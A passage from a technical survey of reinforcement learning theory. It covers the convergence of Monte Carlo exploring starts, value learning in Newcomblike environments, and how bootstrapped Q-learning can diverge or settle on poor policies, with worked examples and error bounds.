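Tsitsiklis (2002) proved the first general convergence result in *On the Convergence of Optimistic Policy Iteration*. According to Wang and colleagues, the result requires a discount factor below 1, initial-visit updates and starting pairs drawn uniformly from the whole table. Few real problems allow uniform starts. For example, nobody can sample uniformly from the roughly 10⁴⁵ positions in chess.

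In their companion paper, Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that updating all actions within each state equally often is enough for convergence, even if some states get far more updates than others. In chess, for example, episodes could start from any mix of positions, as long as every position always has some minimum chance of being chosen. The agent would then pick its first move uniformly from the legal moves, and there are usually only tens of these.

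The central step of the proof is short. Suppose the current policy π takes action a in some state, so a has the highest estimate there: q(a) ≥ q(b). If both actions get updates of the same average size c, their new estimates are

(1 − c) q(a) + c Qπ(a) and (1 − c) q(b) + c Qπ(b)

The old estimates favoured a, so b can overtake a only if b's true value under the current policy is at least as high, that is, if Qπ(b) ≥ Qπ(a). The agent therefore switches only to actions that are at least as good under its current policy, and by the policy improvement theorem, such switches never make the policy worse.

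The argument fails if the updates differ in size. In the one-state problem, suppose the estimates are 1.1 for "move" and 1.0 for "stay", and one round of updates closes 1% of the gap to the target for "move" and 9% for "stay". The new estimates are about 1.19 and 1.72, so "stay" now has the higher estimate even though its true value is lower by 1.

Noise can still cause a bad switch when two estimates are close. Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that, late enough in training, there is at least some fixed positive probability p that the next change of policy is an improvement or that the agent is already optimal and stays so. An agent can only improve a finite number of times before it is optimal, and it has infinitely many chances to complete such a series of improvements, so it eventually does. This argument gives no useful bound on how long this takes, since the probability of completing the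 series in one attempt could be as low as p raised to the power of the number of policies.

An agent that wants to favour some first actions can correct for this through the learning rate. In *Exploring Starts Are Not Enough*, Oliviers and Vinnicombe prove that initial-visit MCES converges to Q\* if the agent uses

η = α / g(a | s)

where α is a learning rate shared by all pairs and g(a | s) is the probability of opening with action a, given that the episode starts in state s. The agent knows this probability because it chooses the action itself. In the one-state problem, the greedy action would get a ninth as many updates as the other action, but its steps would be nine times as large. The average pull on "move" would then exceed the pull on "stay" by 1 at the trap, whichever action was greedy, so the estimates would leave it.

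The usual 1/n rule also gives rarer actions larger steps, but it corrects for how often the agent chose them in the past. Dividing by g corrects for how often the agent chooses them now, which is the relevant frequency when exploration changes with the policy. However, dividing by g gives very rare actions very large steps, so their estimates could be noisy until α is small.

Both theorems require initial-visit updates, because the agent controls how often each entry changes only with such updates. These updates discard most of each episode, and Wang and colleagues found the original first-visit method much more efficient in experiments. Oliviers and Vinnicombe compared the two methods in a small one-state experiment with a discount factor of 0.5. From low starting estimates, both took about the same number of updates (68 and 70) to settle on the optimal policy. From high starting estimates,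 initial-visit runs kept the optimal policy throughout, while first-visit runs switched back and forth and took 43 updates on average to settle.

### Problems without loops and problems with short horizons

Wang and colleagues prove that first-visit MCES with averaged returns converges without any correction to its updates if an agent following an optimal policy never visits the same state twice in an episode. Blackjack has this property, and so does any deterministic problem in which every optimal policy reaches a terminal state.

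The proof is easiest to follow when no policy can revisit a state. One can then put the states in order, with every action leading to a later state:

1. In the last state before the end, returns do not depend on any later choice. Their averages converge to the true values, so the agent eventually chooses correctly there for good.
2. From then on, returns from the state before it reflect the correct later choice. Earlier returns may have been misleading, but there are only finitely many of them, so their effect on the average fades to zero.
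3. The same argument applies to each earlier state in turn.

The update frequencies can be arbitrarily unequal, as long as every pair keeps getting updates. The ring problems have no such order, because the value of each state depends on the agent's choices in all the others, including those that lead back to it. *Optimistic Policy Iteration for MDPs with Acyclic Transient State Structure* (Lubars, Winnicki et al., 2021) proves convergence for a related class of problems, in which loops occur only within groups of states that the agent can never leave and every policy produces the same pattern of possible transitions.

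Including the time step in the state removes loops from any problem with a fixed time limit. For example, a ring of 13 states with a limit of 100 steps becomes a problem with 1,300 states, none of which can occur twice in an episode. However, the table is larger and each entry is visited less often.

A small discount factor also helps. As Oliviers and Vinnicombe note, Delattre and Fournier prove convergence for discount factors below 1/2 in *Markov decision processes* (2025). The one-state problem shows why 1/2 might be the threshold. The target for "move" is at least 1, and the target for "stay" is at most γ/(1 − γ), which is less than 1 when γ < 1/2. Every target for "stay" is then below every target for "move", so no pattern of updates can keep "stay" ahead. But few applications can use such a small discount factor, since a reward ten steps away would count for less than a thousandth of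 its value.

### When the environment responds to the policy

In all the examples so far, the optimal policy is greedy for its own Q-function, so an agent that reached it and learned its values accurately would keep it. This is not guaranteed if the environment responds to the policy itself, as in the earlier example with a rival who studies the agent's policy. Bell and colleagues call such environments Newcomblike, after a thought experiment that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969.

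In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It can take only the opaque box or take both. A predictor who knows the agent's policy has put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. In Bell and colleagues' version, the agent can randomise. If its policy takes only the opaque box with probability p, the predictor fills that box with probability p. The action values are then

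- opaque box only: 1,000,000p
- both boxes: 1,000,000p + 1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more for every p, because the contents do not depend on which action the agent happens to draw from its policy. But the policy's average reward is

1,000 + 999,000p

The expected payoff is highest at p = 1, where the agent always takes only the opaque box and gets $1,000,000. Greedy improvement with exact values moves the agent to p = 0, where it gets $1,000. The agent loses $999,000 because the Q-function, though correct for each fixed policy, can't represent the effect of changing the policy.

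Exploration does not reveal the problem. Suppose the agent takes both boxes 95% of the time and explores by taking only the opaque box the other 5%. Its average reward is $50,950, almost all of which it gets because it explores. But it learns values of $50,000 for the opaque box and $51,000 for both, so exploring seems to cost it $1,000 each time.

The result depends on what the predictor responds to. If the predictor instead guessed each individual action with 99% accuracy, taking only the opaque box would return $990,000 on average and taking both would return $11,000. Bell and colleagues note that this version is an ordinary MDP. Regression on observed returns would favour taking only the opaque box.

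The theorem that value learning can converge only to ratifiable policies, whose actions are all optimal given the policy itself, requires two assumptions. The agent must become greedy in the limit, and whenever its policy converges, its estimates must converge to that policy's true values. Tabular Q-learning meets the second condition if the agent explores forever, its learning rates are suitable and the environment responds continuously to the policy. In Newcomb's problem, the only ratifiable policy is to take both boxes, so an agent that meets both assumptions can't converge to the optimal policy of taking one.

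Without endless exploration, the theorem requires only that all actions the policy still takes have equal value. Any deterministic policy meets this condition. An agent that stopped exploring early enough could therefore keep taking only the opaque box, because it would never learn that taking both boxes pays more.

Bell and colleagues also prove that a ratifiable policy exists in every environment that responds continuously to the agent's policy, but an agent may be unable to reach it. In a problem called Death in Damascus, the agent chooses between two cities and gets a reward of 10 only if Death, who can predict its policy, goes to the other. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which is also optimal. An ε-greedy agent always favours one city, so it never converges. A softmax agent can randomise evenly, and in a variant where the ideal split is 2/3 to 1/3, softmax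 agents reliably found it in simulations if their temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a three-action problem in which learning pushes the agent away from the only ratifiable policy whenever it gets close, so a softmax agent almost surely never converges.

These theorems limit where a policy can converge, but they don't guarantee that it will converge. In Newcomb's problem, unequal updates can even help. Suppose the agent takes its greedy action 95% of the time and makes small updates with the same learning rate for both actions. If its estimates start at $900,000 for the opaque box and $0 for both boxes, the average updates bring both estimates to just under $950,000. Whenever "both boxes" gets slightly ahead, the agent starts taking both, the predictor stops filling the opaque box, and the estimate for "both boxes" falls quickly because that action now gets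 most of the updates. The same balance calculation as in the one-state problem shows that "both boxes" is greedy in only about one round in 17,000, and the agent earns about $950,000 per round.

The agent's policy never converges, so this doesn't contradict the theorem. The same mechanism trapped the agent near 1.014, but here it keeps the agent close to the best policy. If both estimates start near zero, with the one for "both boxes" slightly higher, the agent instead settles on taking both boxes.

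Decision theorists disagree about whether a rational agent should follow a ratifiable policy in such problems, and many defend taking both boxes. Judged by expected return, though, taking both boxes is a failure. Bell and colleagues expect milder versions of this failure in practice, for example with self-driving cars. Careful driving might do better in a trial that randomly alternates between careful and aggressive driving, since other drivers don't know which style the car is using that day. If the cars then always drive carefully, other drivers may learn this and start to cut them off, which slows journeys and removes some of the safety benefit measured in the trial.

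## Targets built from the model's own estimates

Most of the failures described so far can occur even when the agent learns from observed returns. Many practical methods, including Q-learning and DQN, use bootstrapped targets instead, so an error in the estimate for one state can also spread to the states that lead to it.

### Fitted Q-iteration and Q-learning

Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a Q-function to bootstrapped targets, using a fixed set of recorded transitions. Each round uses the current Q-function f to compute a target for every transition, r + γ max f(s′, a′), or just r if the episode ended there. It then fits a new function to these targets, and the new function replaces f in the next round.

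Each fit is ordinary regression on fixed labels, but the labels change between rounds because each one includes the previous model's estimate for the next state. If the Q-values are stored in a table that starts at zero and the data cover every state-action pair, the labels in round k equal the best return the agent could collect in k steps, so they approach Q\* as k grows.

A smaller function class usually can't match the labels exactly. If T f stands for the average labels computed from f, and Π for the least-squares fit, the process stops changing when

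f = Π T f

This is the projected Bellman equation. Its solutions can depend on the mix of data, as in the earlier examples with different amounts of exploration.

Q-learning doesn't wait for a complete fit. After each transition, it moves the weights a small step towards a label computed from the current weights. For a linear model with features φ(s, a) and step size α, the update is

w ← w + α [r + γ max f(s′, a′) − f(s, a)] φ(s, a)

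The update treats the label as a constant, although changing w also changes the label. DQN compromises between the two methods by taking its labels from an older copy of the network, which it replaces from time to time.

*A Switching System Theory of Q-Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lee and Lim, 2026) shows that fitted Q-iteration and the averaged Q-learning update have the same fixed points if the data include every state-action pair and no feature is redundant. But one method can reach a fixed point while the other moves away from it.

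### Diverging or settling on a bad answer

The best-known problem with bootstrapping is divergence. In a 1995 example by Leemon Baird, all rewards are zero, so weights of zero would be exactly right, but the weights grow without limit. Divergence is different from settling on a bad policy, and it doesn't always affect the agent's choices, because multiplying all estimates by the same positive number doesn't change which action has the highest estimate.

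Lee and Lim give an example in which repeated fitting diverges even though there is only one action, and so only one possible policy. Two states both lead to the second state, all rewards are zero, and γ = 0.9. The model has one weight w, with a feature of 1 for the first state and −10 for the second, and 99% of the data come from the first state. Starting from w = 1, both labels are 0.9 × (−10) = −9, and the new fitted weight is about −4. The next is about +16, and the weight keeps growing in magnitude. Averaged Q-learning with a step size of 0.1 reaches the correct weight of zero in one update.

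The second example has one state and a feature of 10. Fitted Q-iteration shrinks the weight by 10% per round, while Q-learning with a step size of 0.5 multiplies it by −4 each time. Any step size below 0.2 would make Q-learning converge. The first example needs different data. If half came from each state, fitted Q-iteration would multiply the weight by about 0.8 per round and converge. *Fitted Q-Evaluation without Bellman Completeness via Occupancy Weighting* (2025) develops a related remedy for evaluating a fixed policy, reweighting the data so that the repeated fits converge.

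Bootstrapping can also converge to a much worse answer than regression on returns. *A Counterexample to Temporal Differences Learning* (Bertsekas, 1995) gives an example in which the agent moves from state 50 to 49, then 48, and so on down to 0. Each step costs 1, except the first, which has a cost of −49. The total remaining cost is therefore i from every state i up to 49, and 0 from state 50. The model estimates this total as i × w, where w is a learned weight. Regression on the observed totals gives w ≈ 0.94, which is nearly right for every state except state 50. Bootstrapping gives w ≈ −0.96, which has the wrong sign.

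The 49 ordinary states pull w towards 1 more weakly with bootstrapping than with observed totals. With observed totals, state i pulls with a force of i² × (1 − w). With bootstrapping, its label is 1 + (i − 1)w, which falls along with w, so the force is only i × (1 − w). The unusual first step can then outweigh all the others. The chain involves no choices, but an agent using these estimates to choose between starting in state 10 and state 40 would pick 40, whose true total cost is four times as high.

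This doesn't make observed returns better in general. Bertsekas mentions that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program played better when it relied more on bootstrapping.

Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Does DQN Learn?*, measured how often training makes a policy worse. They trained DQN from random initial networks on 100 random MDPs, each with 10 states and 10 actions, and compared the greedy policies before and after training. In over half of the runs, the final policy was worse than the initial one, and in about 20% it was much worse. Replacing one random policy with another would also give a worse policy about half the time, so by this count DQN did no better than chance. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of bootstrapping from those of shifting data or poor tuning.

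### Choices that no policy can combine

A bootstrapped label is calculated as if the agent will take the highest-valued action in the next state. But the model may be unable to express a policy that takes both this action and the one that led to that state. *Non-delusional Q-learning and Value Iteration* (Lu, Schuurmans and Boutilier, 2018) calls the resulting error delusional bias.

Their main example has four states and no discounting, and episodes start in state 1. "Continue" leads to the next state, except in state 4, where it gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode. In states 2, 3 and 4, "stop" ends the episode with no reward. In state 1, "stop" gives a reward of 0.3 and usually ends the episode, but with probability 0.1 it moves the agent to state 4.

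The model has two weights, w₁ and w₂. The agent collects data by choosing between the two actions with a coin flip, so the data don't depend on the policy. The last two columns show the labels and estimates after Q-learning has converged:

| State and action | Formula for estimate | Visits per episode | Label | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, stop | w₂ | 0.5 | 0.328 | 0.279 |
| 1, continue | 0.8 w₁ | 0.5 | 0 | −0.188 |
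| 2, stop | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| 2, continue | 0.8 w₁ | 0.25 | 0.235 | −0.188 |
| 3, stop | 0 | 0.125 | 0 | 0 |
| 3, continue | −w₁ | 0.125 | 0.279 | 0.235 |
| 4, stop | w₂ | 0.0875 | 0 | 0.279 |
| 4, continue | −w₁ | 0.0875 | 2 | 0.235 |

Continuing in every state would earn 2, but the model can't express this policy because continuing in state 2 requires a positive w₁ and continuing in state 3 requires a negative one. The best policy it can express stops in state 1 and continues in state 4. Weights of −2 and 0.5 produce this policy, which is worth 0.3 + 0.1 × 2 = 0.5.

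Q-learning instead converges to w₁ ≈ −0.235 and w₂ ≈ 0.279. With these weights, stopping in state 4 has a higher estimate than continuing, so the agent stops there too and earns only 0.3. These weights are the only fixed point. If we set the average update to zero for each possible greedy policy and solve for the weights, every other solution has a greedy policy different from the one we assumed.

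The label for continuing in state 2 contributes to the mistake. It is 0.235 because it is calculated as if the agent will also continue in state 3, which no policy in the class can do. Fitting this label pushes w₁ up towards zero, which lowers the estimate for continuing in state 4. If the label were calculated as if the agent stops in state 3, it would be 0. The weights would then settle at about −0.308 and 0.282, and the agent would continue in state 4 and earn 0.5.

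However, exact Q-values also fail in this example. Suppose regression used the exact Q-values of the best expressible policy and the same coin-flip data. Continuing in state 2 is worth 2 under this policy, because the agent would then also continue in states 3 and 4. The fit gives w₁ ≈ −0.04 and w₂ ≈ 0.43, so the agent switches to stopping in state 4. After another round with exact values, the agent still stops there, but the estimates are close, at 0.253 for continuing and 0.255 for stopping.

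A Q-function allows any first action, so it includes values for combinations of actions that the model may be unable to express, whether those values come from bootstrapping or from observed returns. Bootstrapping adds to the problem because each label can combine many freely chosen actions, one from each earlier round.

In another example from Lu and colleagues, the model can express only two policies, each of which takes the same action everywhere. One earns 2 and the other 1.9. Training with γ = 1 produces the worse policy and training with γ = 0 produces the better one, even though both are judged by their undiscounted return. With γ = 0 the labels are the immediate rewards, so there is no bootstrapping. Lu and colleagues call this result the discounting paradox and construct a similar problem in which the difference in return can be arbitrarily large.

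### Tracking which choices are compatible

Lu and colleagues' remedy stores several values for each state-action pair. Each value comes with an information set, the set of weights whose greedy policy makes all the choices that value depends on. The update carries back the values of all next actions, rather than only the maximum, and drops any whose information set is empty.

In the four-state example, it works like this:

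1. In state 4, continuing is worth 2 and stopping is worth 0.
2. In state 3, continuing is worth 2 if the policy also continues in state 4, and 0 if it stops there.
3. In state 2, continuing is compatible only with stopping in state 3, so it is worth 0. The method drops the value of 2.
4. In state 1, continuing is worth 0. Stopping is worth 0.5 if the policy continues in state 4, and 0.3 if it stops there.

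The method then picks the highest value in state 1, which is 0.5, and returns weights that produce this policy. Lu and colleagues prove that the method always finds the best policy in the class if it stores the values in a table and uses the model only to restrict which policies are allowed.

They also tested it on small grids with rewards in three corners, using linear models with random features. Standard methods produced policies with zero value in 9 of 10 trials on a 4 × 4 grid and in all 10 trials on a 5 × 5 grid. The new method produced policies nearly as good as the optimal policy.

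The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of information sets. Lu and colleagues prove that, for a given model, this number grows only polynomially with the number of states, but the exponent depends on the model's complexity. For a linear model with d features and two actions, the main factor in their bound on the computation per round is the number of states to the power 2d. With 1,000 states and 10 features, this is 10⁶⁰, although the actual number of sets may be far smaller. The method must also check whether any weights satisfy a given set of choices. For linear models, this means solving a system of linear inequalities, but for neural networks the problem is NP-hard, and no efficient general algorithm is known.

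*ConQUR* (Su, Ooi and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces the strict check with a penalty. If a label was computed assuming the agent would take a certain action in some state, the penalty discourages later fits from giving other actions in that state higher estimates. For example, if the assumed action now has an estimate of 3 and another has 5, the penalty is 2 times an adjustable constant. *ConQUR* also trains several Q-functions based on different choices of the assumed actions and keeps the promising ones.

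These changes improved scores in various Atari games, sometimes dramatically, and Su and colleagues conclude that delusional bias occurs in practice. This evidence is indirect, because the penalty also makes the greedy policy change less often, which could improve scores for reasons unrelated to delusional bias.

### Two solutions when the model can represent Q\*

If the function class contains Q\*, then Q\* solves the projected Bellman equation, because updating it gives Q\* again. But other functions can solve the equation too. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* constructs such a case with two states, two actions and γ = 0.75. The example uses costs, so lower values are better:

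| State and action | True cost | Made-up cost | Q\* | Q-function for made-up costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, action 0 | 3.33 | 3.33 | 4.94 | 6.56 |
| 0, action 1 | 1.03 | 4.49 | 2.92 | 8.57 |
| 1, action 0 | 2.34 | 0.83 | 4.41 | 5.41 |
| 1, action 1 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 1.92 | 3.68 |

The model's two features are the two Q-functions in the last columns. Weights of 1 and 0 give exactly Q\*, whose greedy policy always takes action 1. Weights of 0 and 1 give the other function, whose greedy policy takes action 0 in state 0 and action 1 in state 1.

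If the agent follows this second policy without exploring, it only sees the first and last rows, where the true and made-up costs are the same. The wrong Q-function fits the labels in those rows exactly, so the regression leaves it unchanged. The agent's cost from state 0 is 6.56 instead of the optimal 2.92. Taking action 1 there once and then returning to its usual policy would lower the cost to about 5.10, but the model's estimate is 8.57.

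A little exploration doesn't solve the problem. If the agent takes random actions 0.1% of the time and otherwise follows a nearly greedy softmax policy, the second solution only moves to weights of about 0.008 and 0.994. A table would learn the true values even from such rare visits, but this model has only two weights for four values, so the two most frequently visited rows largely determine the fit. When the agent chose all its actions at random, the only solution was the correct one.

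The paper therefore suggests training several times and keeping the policy with the lowest estimated cost. In 500 runs from a starting point chosen to lie between the two solutions, about half reached each one. Bellman completeness would rule out the second solution if the data included every state-action pair. This condition requires that applying the Bellman update to any function in the class gives a function that is also in the class.

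### A small Bellman error can hide wrong values

The Bellman error is the difference between an estimate and its average bootstrapped label, which are the two sides of the Bellman equation. It can be calculated without knowing the true values, but it isn't a reliable measure of accuracy. *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?* (Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues, 2022) shows that the error can be zero on all the data while the estimated values are arbitrarily wrong.

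Their two-state example can be extended by adding a choice in the first state. Going left gives a reward of 1 and ends the episode. Going right gives no reward and leads to a second state, where the agent receives no further reward. The discount factor is 0.9. The data include both choices, but no transitions from the second state.

Suppose the model estimates values of 1 for going left, 9 for going right and 10 for the second state. The label for going right is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, which matches the estimate, so the Bellman error is zero on all the data. The agent therefore goes right and earns nothing, because the true value of going right is 0.

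Complete data don't fully solve the problem, because errors in successive states can cancel. If Δ is the error in the current value and Δ′ the error in the next one, then

Bellman error = Δ − γ × average of Δ′

With γ = 0.99, a model that overestimates every Q-value by 100 has a Bellman error of only 1. A model whose Q-values are each off by +1 or −1 at random has about the same average Bellman error. The first model's values are much less accurate, but only the second model can rank the actions incorrectly. Neither the Bellman error nor the error in the Q-values therefore shows which model would choose better actions.

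Fujimoto and colleagues compared two ways of evaluating a fixed expert policy for simulated robots. Bellman residual minimization adjusts the model to minimize the Bellman error directly. Fitted Q-evaluation works like fitted Q-iteration, except that the labels use the expert's next action instead of the best one. The data came either from the expert itself or from a version of it with added noise. The value error is a fraction of the average true value:

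| Robot and data | Bellman error, direct | Bellman error, fitted | Value error, direct | Value error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, no noise | 0.96 | 38.96 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.1 | 2.02 | 1,375.71 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| HalfCheetah, noise 0.5 | 0.09 | 144.04 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Humanoid, no noise | 1.11 | 45.58 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Humanoid, noise 0.5 | 0.07 | 483.69 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

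Fitted Q-evaluation produced more accurate values than direct minimization of the Bellman error on every noisy dataset for all five robots, although its Bellman errors were often thousands of times larger. Direct minimization can reduce the error by changing the label instead of correcting the estimate, which fitted Q-evaluation prevents by holding the labels fixed during each fit. Fitted Q-evaluation still depends on the model making reasonable estimates for actions missing from the data.

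Fujimoto and colleagues did find that the Bellman error correlated strongly with the value error among models trained with the same method on the expert's own data. *Revisiting Bellman Errors for Offline Model Selection* (Zitovsky et al., 2022) argues that the Bellman error can help choose between models trained on previously collected data, and that earlier poor results came from estimating and using it incorrectly.

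### Cart-pole without bootstrapping

*Is Q-learning an Ill-posed Problem?* (Wissmann, Hein and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of Q-learning's instability comes from bootstrapping. It used cart-pole, a standard task in which the agent balances a pole on a cart by pushing the cart left or right. A random policy collected 20,000 transitions, and every version of the method learned from this same data. The Q-function was a neural network with 64 hidden units.

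They removed the suspected causes one at a time:

1. The first version was ordinary fitted Q-iteration with a neural network.
2. The second version replaced the bootstrapped part of each label with a simulated return. It learned a model of the cart and pole from the data, and used it to simulate what would happen if the agent followed its current greedy policy.
3. The third version used the true equations of the task instead of the learned model. The simulations ran for 1,000 steps with γ = 0.99, which made the labels accurate to within 0.005.

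Each change made training more stable. But even with nearly exact labels, only 28 of the 100 rounds produced a successful policy. A policy counted as successful if it balanced the pole for at least 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting positions. The policy from round 18 succeeded, for example, but the one from round 19 failed badly.

Wissmann and colleagues then saved the labels from each of the first 20 rounds and trained 100 networks on each set, changing only the random seed. In nearly all rounds, the resulting policies varied widely in quality. Neither the training error nor the validation error predicted which ones would work.

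They attribute this to sudden jumps in the true Q-function. When they calculated it for 10,000 slightly different pole angles, neighbouring angles often had very different values, even though the simulation was deterministic. The network fitted a smooth average through these jumps, so it could overestimate one action and underestimate the other. The jumps also appeared for a policy that always pushes left, so they don't come from Q-learning. They probably occur partly because an episode ends as soon as the pole passes a fixed angle, so a tiny change in the starting angle can add or remove a whole step of reward.

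The action gaps are probably small as well. A successful policy collects a reward of nearly 1 per step, so its values are close to 100 with γ = 0.99. One wrong push usually lowers the return only slightly if the agent can correct it on the next step. An error of 1% in the estimates could therefore reverse the ranking of the two actions, and repeating such mistakes makes the pole fall.

Bootstrapping was part of the problem, since training became much more stable without it. But some failures remained after it was removed, and shifting data can't explain them either, because the dataset was fixed. The most likely explanation is that regression errors put the actions in the wrong order, as in the one-state examples.

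Wissmann and colleagues conclude that learning Q-values can be an ill-posed problem even in simple tasks. One task with one small network can't show how common this is, and a larger network or data from better policies might have reduced the errors. But the network could clearly represent a successful policy, because it did so in more than a quarter of the rounds, and these policies were then lost as the fitting continued.

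## Conditions that guarantee a good policy

The cart-pole networks chose poor actions even though their estimates were probably off by only a few percent, while other models choose correctly despite much larger errors. The accuracy needed to choose well depends on the action gaps and on how often the agent acts, and regression may or may not reach it, depending on the data and the function class.

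### How accurate the estimates must be

Suppose a function f is within ε of Q\* for every state and action. Let g be the smallest action gap in any state. If ε is less than g/2, the greedy policy for f is optimal. For an optimal action a\* and a worse action a,

f(s, a\*) ≥ Q\*(s, a\*) − ε ≥ Q\*(s, a) + g − ε
> Q\*(s, a) + ε ≥ f(s, a)

A worse action therefore never has the highest estimate, however long the problem lasts.

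This condition is hard to meet when action gaps are tiny compared with the values, as they probably are in cart-pole. But even when the errors are larger than half the gap, the loss has a limit. Let π be the greedy policy for f. It takes a worse action only if f rates that action at least as high as a\*, and with errors of at most ε, this can happen only if the true values differ by at most 2ε. The agent may make such a mistake at every step, so

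V\*(s) − Vπ(s) = [V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s))] + γ E[V\*(s′) − Vπ(s′)] ≤ 2ε + γL

where L is the largest loss from any state. This also holds for the state where the loss is L, so L ≤ 2ε + γL, and therefore

L ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)

If the agent looks one step ahead with estimated state values instead, an error of ε in the next state's value changes an action's estimate by only γε, so the bound becomes 2γε/(1 − γ).

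With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.01, the two bounds are 2 and 1.98. The loss can therefore be 200 times as large as the error in any single estimate.

A problem with one state shows that this can happen. "Work" gives a reward of 0.0199, "rest" gives none, and both lead back to the same state. Working is worth 1.99, and resting once before working is worth 0.99 × 1.99 = 1.9701. Suppose the model estimates 1.98 for working and 1.9801 for resting, each off by exactly 0.01. The agent then rests forever and loses 1.99, close to the bound of 2, because it repeats a loss of about 0.02 at every step.

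Baxter and Bartlett point out that the state-value bound is also attainable, and they object to using it to justify fitting value functions. The bound depends on the worst-case error, but most algorithms minimise a mean squared error. In many practical problems, even the smallest achievable worst-case error is too large for the bound to be useful.

### From average error to policy loss

Suppose the data contain a million state–action pairs, each appearing equally often, and the root mean squared error of the fit is 0.01. One pair could still be off by 10, because 10² divided by a million is 0.01². Putting ε = 10 into the bound with γ = 0.99 gives a possible loss of 2,000, in a problem where no policy can earn more than 100.

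However, an error on one pair in a million matters much less if no policy visits that pair often. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, use a standard measure of coverage called the concentrability coefficient, C. It is the smallest number such that, for every policy, every time step and every state–action pair,

probability of being at the pair at that step ≤ C × the pair's share of the data

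A policy may use a different rule at each step. If C is finite, the mean squared error under any policy at any step is at most C times the mean squared error on the data.

This turns average error into a bound on policy loss. By the performance difference lemma, the greedy policy's loss is a discounted sum of V\*(s) − Q\*(s, π(s)) over the states it visits. Each of these terms is at most the error for the optimal action plus the error for the chosen action. Some policy produces each of the resulting combinations of state and action, since an agent could follow π up to that step and then switch to the optimal action. If e is the root mean squared error in Q\* on the data, then

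loss ≤ 2√C × e / (1 − γ)

This is the worst-case bound with ε replaced by √C × e. For a single decision, γ = 0 and the bound has the same form as Qian and Murphy's bound for choosing treatments.

Suppose, for example, that no policy is ever more than 25 times as likely to visit a state-action pair as the data distribution is to sample it, so C = 25. With γ = 0.9 and e = 0.01, the loss is at most 2 × 5 × 0.01 / 0.1 = 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, this is a tenth of the highest possible value.

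The size of C depends on how much the paths of different policies overlap. In the work-or-rest problem, equal data on both actions give C = 2 for any number of steps, because every sequence of actions passes through the same state. In a tree where two actions always lead to different new states, 20 decisions produce 1,048,576 endings. For each ending, some policy reaches it with certainty, so C is at least 1,048,576 for any dataset. Chen and Jiang prove that without restrictions on the environment, efficient learning can be impossible even with the most favourable data distribution.

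Requiring the data to cover every policy can seem excessive. *Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) considers a choice between two actions in which the data mostly contain the good one. If the good action makes up 99% of the data, C is 100 because some policies choose the bad action. Covering only the optimal policy would require a coefficient of about 1.01.

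A greedy agent will choose the bad action if its estimate is too high, and that estimate can be off by ten times the root mean squared error. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) explains how pessimistic methods avoid this. They choose the policy with the highest lower confidence bound on its return, so an overestimate alone can't make them favor a poorly sampled action. How much worse the learned policy is than any given comparison policy then depends on how well the data cover the comparison policy, not every policy. But these methods need reliable confidence bounds, which are hard to get from neural networks.

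### What the function class must contain

The bound above uses the error in Q\*, but no round of the recipe fits Q\* directly. Each round fits the current policy's returns or labels computed from the previous fit. Three conditions on the function class are common in the theory:

| Condition | What the class must contain | Does it survive adding functions? |
|---|---|---|
| Realizability of Q\* | Q\* | Yes |
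| All-policy realizability | The Q-function of every policy | Yes |
| Bellman completeness | The average bootstrapped labels computed from each of its own functions | Not always |

A class that satisfies all-policy realizability contains Q\*, since Q\* is the Q-function of an optimal policy. A finite Bellman-complete class must also contain Q\*. As Chen and Jiang note, repeated Bellman updates bring any function closer to Q\*, and completeness keeps those updates in the class, so if the class is finite they must eventually reach Q\*. Neither condition implies the other. For example, a class that contains only Q\* is complete, because updating Q\* gives Q\* again, but it usually lacks the Q-functions of other policies.

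All-policy realizability is the natural condition for Monte Carlo targets. When it holds, every fit is exact and the method becomes policy iteration, provided that the agent collects fresh returns in every round, the data cover every state-action pair, and each fit runs to completion on unlimited data. (With partial updates, even a table can fail if the agent updates some actions more than others.) Young and Sutton's models did not satisfy all-policy realizability, because they could match each policy's values only on the states that policy visited.

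For bootstrapped targets, the earlier MDP with states A and B shows why Q\* alone is not enough. Left in A pays 2, and right leads to B, where left pays 1 and right pays 5. Consider three functions:

| Function | A, left | A, right | B, left | B, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q\* | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| g | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| h | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

Suppose the class contains Q\* and g but not h, and fitted Q-iteration starts from g. The labels are then 2, 1, 1 and 5, which are the values of h. Let the four pairs make up 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of the data. The function g misses only the last label, with a mean squared error of 0.1 × 5² = 2.5. Q\* misses only the second, with an error of 0.3 × 4² = 4.8. The regression therefore returns g at every iteration, so the agent always goes left in A and earns 2 instead of 5.

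If h is added to the class, the first round fits h, the labels computed from h are exactly Q\*, and the agent goes right. Neither poor coverage nor too little data causes the failure, since C is only 10 and all the labels are exact.

The class was complete when it contained only Q\*. Adding g made it incomplete, and adding h made it complete again. A table is also complete because it contains every function, but classes of intermediate size may not be. In ordinary regression, replacing a model that underfits with a richer one that includes it can only improve the best available fit. Here, each added function produces its own labels, and the class must contain those too. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that a single extra function can break completeness, even though one would expect it to make learning hardly any harder.

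Under completeness, fitted Q-iteration has a guarantee. Split the error after round k into two parts:

f_k − Q\* = (f_k − T f_{k−1}) + (T f_{k−1} − T Q\*)

Here T f is the average label computed from f. The first part is the error of the latest regression. The second is the previous round's error, reduced by at least a factor of γ. If every regression has a root mean squared error of at most e, the errors add up to at most √C × e/(1 − γ) under any policy, so the greedy policy's loss is at most

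2√C × e / (1 − γ)²

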